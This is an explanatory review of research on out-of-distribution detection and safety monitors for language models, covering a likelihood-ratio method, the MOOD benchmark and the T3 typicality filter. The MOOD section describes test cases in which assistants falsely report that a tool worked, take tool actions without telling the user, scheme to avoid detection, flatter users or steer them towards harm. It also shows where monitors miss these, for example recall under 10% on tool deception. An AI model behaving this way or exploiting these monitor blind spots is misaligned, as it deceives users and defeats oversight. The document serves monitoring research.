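Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on three collections of requests to automated assistants, each of which includes out-of-scope requests. In SNIPS, for example, they treated questions about the weather and restaurant bookings as out of scope and fine-tuned on the other five kinds of request. The table gives the results for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

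| Collection | AUROC, probability alone | AUROC, ratio | False-positive rate at 95% recall, probability alone | False-positive rate at 95% recall, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.96 | 0.99 | 17% | 2% |
| SNIPS | 0.91 | 0.99 | 39% | 3% |
| CLINC150 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 54% | 38% |

The ratio helped on all three collections, but its false-positive rate on CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of in-scope request, would still be far too high for most services. An older method that also learned from each request's label did much better there, with an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 9%.

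In another experiment, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones were sentences from film reviews. Probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, while the ratio scored 1.000. Zhang and colleagues explain that the posts had lower total probability because they were much longer. Perplexity corrects for length, so this result exaggerates the ratio's advantage over an ordinary perplexity filter.

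### Where the ratio does worse

The ratio cancels out general improbability, which is a disadvantage when that improbability is the useful signal. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on legitimate text messages only, probability alone detected spam with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the ratio. They attribute this to spammers' deliberate misspellings, which have low probability under both models. Garbled prompts and adversarial suffixes would likely have low probability under both models too, so the ratio is a poor replacement for the perplexity filters described earlier.

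The ratio also worked poorly on questions sent to specialised models. An operator would want to detect such questions. For example, when MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated what percentage of the states have one and answered 30.

Zhang and colleagues paired MetaMath and a legal model each with three collections of general questions. They computed the ratio for the question and then for the model's answer.

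| Model | General questions | AUROC, ratio of the question | AUROC, ratio of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| MetaMath | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| MetaMath | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Legal model | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Legal model | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Legal model | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The question's ratio was worse than guessing in four of the six cases. Zhang and colleagues say that questions are often too short to be informative, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an uninformative score would have an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.13. The answer's ratio was better than guessing every time, but a system can compute it only after the model has answered.

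### A benchmark of unforeseen misbehaviour

The ratio needs a model with a narrow specialty, and it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar for a general chat model. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training their own monitors on a restricted collection of data. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

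A monitor in MOOD is meant to detect misbehaviour by the assistant from a whole conversation, including the assistant's reply. The training data contain 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus a large set of general instructions with answers. Feng and colleagues left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data and used them as test sets. The prompts in four of these sets are unlike the training prompts, while in the other three only the replies are unusual.

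Such a failure can look ordinary. In one test conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the software that should create it returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. A guard model trained only on successful tool calls is unlikely to flag that reply.

To check the restriction, Feng and colleagues had another language model search samples of the training data for each kind of misbehaviour. For most kinds, it found matches in at most 3% of the guard model's training conversations, and they attribute most matches to mistakes by the checking model. The exception was "controlling" replies, which subtly steer a user towards harming themselves; the checking model found matches for these in 7.8% of conversations. This set may therefore be less unfamiliar than the others.

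They tested four kinds of detector for unfamiliar conversations:

- The ensemble detector trains five guard models and takes the highest of their five scores, in the hope that they disagree on unfamiliar conversations.
- The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned to predict the safe training conversations. Its score is the average over all tokens from both the user and the assistant.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the guard model's internal representation of a conversation is from those of the safe training conversations.
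- The instruction-tuned detector is a chat model that rates how certain it is about whether the assistant behaved properly.

The Mahalanobis distance defined earlier accounts for which features vary together, as well as the spread in each direction. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, because the second point has one feature high and the other low, which is unusual for these features.

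### What the extra detectors caught

Feng and colleagues added each detector's score to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

The researchers set λ as high as they could without lowering recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Each threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors built on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

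| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 46% | 61% | 65% | 70% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a tool exists or worked | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | Takes actions without telling the user | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
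| Scheming | Plans harm and tries to avoid detection | 37% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of being truthful | 50% | 59% | 54% | 60% |
| Controlling | Steers the user towards harm | 83% | 88% | 88% | 90% |

According to the paper's abstract, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together raised average recall from 39% to 45%. That average covers eight sets, one of which contains familiar unsafe conversations on which the guard model already had 91% recall. Over the other seven, which contain the unforeseen kinds, average recall rose from 31% to 39%. This gain is slightly larger than the one in the abstract, but the monitor still missed about three in five of the conversations it was meant to catch.

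Perplexity helped most with jailbreaks and flattery. Sycophantic replies contain improbable praise throughout, which raises the average. In the tool conversations, only a few tokens are improbable, and averaging dilutes their effect, as it does with a short suffix in a long prompt.

Adding perplexity lowered recall on both tool sets. That can happen if the tool conversations have ordinary or low perplexity, because the threshold rises to allow for safe conversations with high perplexity. Tool calls contain many predictable brackets and repeated names, so they may be, like the run of heads, unfamiliar text that is easy to predict. Feng and colleagues didn't test a two-sided score, which would flag unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high.

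Mahalanobis distance did better on the tool and code sets, but its recall there never reached 10%. A plot of internal representations from another model, Qwen2.5, helps explain where the distance works. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near that line, so the distance added little for them. Tool conversations and insecure code lay further from it.

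The Mahalanobis result also depends on how the representation is extracted. Feng and colleagues compared six ways and used the best, the guard model's representation of the last token, which gave an average recall of 45%. The other five gave between 39% and 41%, hardly better than the guard alone. They reported recall for this comparison on the test sets themselves, so the chosen version might do less well on misbehaviour that was truly unforeseen.

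The other two detectors did worse. The five guard models in the ensemble mostly agreed, and their average recall was 37%, below that of a single guard. Adding the chat model's certainty rating raised the guard's average to 41%, but the rating alone caught nothing with three of the six models tested. If a chat model occasionally rates a safe conversation very badly, the threshold has to be set at an extreme value that few unsafe conversations exceed.

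The gain also depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. In a separate table, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by one percentage point when the threshold flagged 0.5% of safe conversations, and by 12 points when it flagged 2%.

### Larger guards and broader training

Feng and colleagues also claim that adding detectors to a small guard model is more effective than using a guard 20 times larger. This is true of Qwen2.5, where the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion version without them. The difference is small, and the small guard was better than the large one at detecting scheming even without detectors.

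The claim didn't hold for Gemma 2. The two-billion-parameter version with both detectors had an average recall of 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter version alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma poorly, because it did worse than the middle-sized one when both had detectors. Better training would presumably have increased its lead over the small model.

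Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma guards on six of the seven test sets and tested each on the seventh. Recall on the unseen set averaged about 52%, compared with 39% with detectors. It was 82% on scheming and 41% on hidden tool calls.

Part of that gain comes from similarities between the sets, since two of them involve deception about tools. The researchers also trained six guards on one extra set each and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The guard trained on six extra sets had no better recall on jailbreaks and sycophancy than this combination. They conclude that broader training doesn't help reliably. That is fair, but the detectors don't help reliably either, and the guard trained on six extra sets caught more on average.

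### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and ran the monitors on them with the thresholds unchanged.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
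| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The most effective detectors flagged almost every Swahili conversation. On a service with few Swahili speakers, a low overall false-positive rate would hide this.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced the false-alarm rate for Swahili to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. This fix takes little work, but Swahili speakers would still get false alarms at more than seven times the intended rate. The operator also has to identify each neglected group before applying the fix, and the first users from that group get false alarms in the meantime.

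### Typicality in embedding space

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) also tries to describe safe text instead of listing threats, but without using next-token probabilities. Its system, T3, represents each prompt as a point in space, using three models that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then compares that point with the points for a reference collection of safe prompts.

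The coin example also applies to such points. If a point has 1,024 independent coordinates, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable location is the centre, but nearly all points lie in a shell about 32 units away because many small deviations add up. Ganguly and colleagues found that 10,000 safe prompts formed a shell of this kind.

For each of the three models, T3 computes four features from the prompt's nearest neighbours, rather than simply measuring distance from the centre. Two show whether the prompt falls inside any reference prompt's neighbourhood, and how many such neighbourhoods it falls inside. The other two show whether any reference prompts fall inside the prompt's own neighbourhood, and what share do. T3 then uses a statistical model fitted only to safe prompts to check whether the 12 features together look normal.

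The paper claims that T3 produces up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. The next table compares the better of T3's two versions with the best competitor on six collections of toxic text. The figures are what the paper calls the false-positive rate at 95% recall, so lower is better.

| Collection | T3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17% | 14% (Perspective API) |
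| Davidson | 3.5% | 11% (Perspective API) |
| HASOC | 19% | 41% (Perspective API) |
| HatEval | 4% | 26% (PolyGuard) |
| OffensEval | 2% | 52% (Perspective API) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 17% | 51% (Perspective API) |

T3 had the lowest rate on five of the six, but its advantage is usually much smaller than the headline figure. For OffensEval, Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction compared with the best baseline, which they take to be DuoGuard at 75%. Perspective API, a commercial service in the same table, had a rate of 52%, and compared with that the reduction is 26-fold. On Davidson the reduction is threefold, and on Civil Comments T3 was slightly worse.

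The reported false-positive rates look like the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed when it passed 95% of the safe ones, although the paper defines them the other way round. One test used 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, and its reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another used 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and its rate of 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

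If so, every method in the table has the same 5% false-positive rate, and T3's advantage is in recall. Catching 98% of OffensEval instead of 48% would still be a large improvement. But if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, as in the earlier examples, only about 2% of T3's flags would be correct.

### What T3's tests compare

In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for chat models, while the toxic texts were largely social media posts and comments. A detector could separate the two by style without recognising toxicity. Friendly tweets and harmless requests about code also differ from typical instructions, so neither the toxicity results nor the near-perfect scores on harmful code requests show how often T3 would flag them. The published results include no equivalent of MOOD's Swahili conversations.

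T3 did much worse when the harmful prompts resembled ordinary requests. On XSTest, its better version had a reported rate of 81% and an AUROC of 0.68.

OR-Bench is a more direct test of false alarms because its safe prompts are ones that safety systems often reject by mistake. T3's better version had a false-alarm rate of 22%, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 had 15%. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts for this test, an advantage they didn't give Llama Guard. But T3 had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.89.

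Two of T3's four features also depend on which other prompts are in the batch, because a prompt's own neighbourhood extends to the nearest prompts tested with it. Removing those two features raised the reported rate on four benchmarks from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The benchmark results may not carry over to real traffic, where most prompts in a batch are safe, or to an operator who checks prompts one at a time and has no batch to compare with.

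The choice of reference prompts also matters. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate preferred from rejected replies in HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about chatbot answers. All the methods they tested, including T3, performed close to chance, with AUROCs of about 0.5. The preferred replies, which served as the safe examples, contained lists of profanities, so a rejected reply with similar language looked typical.
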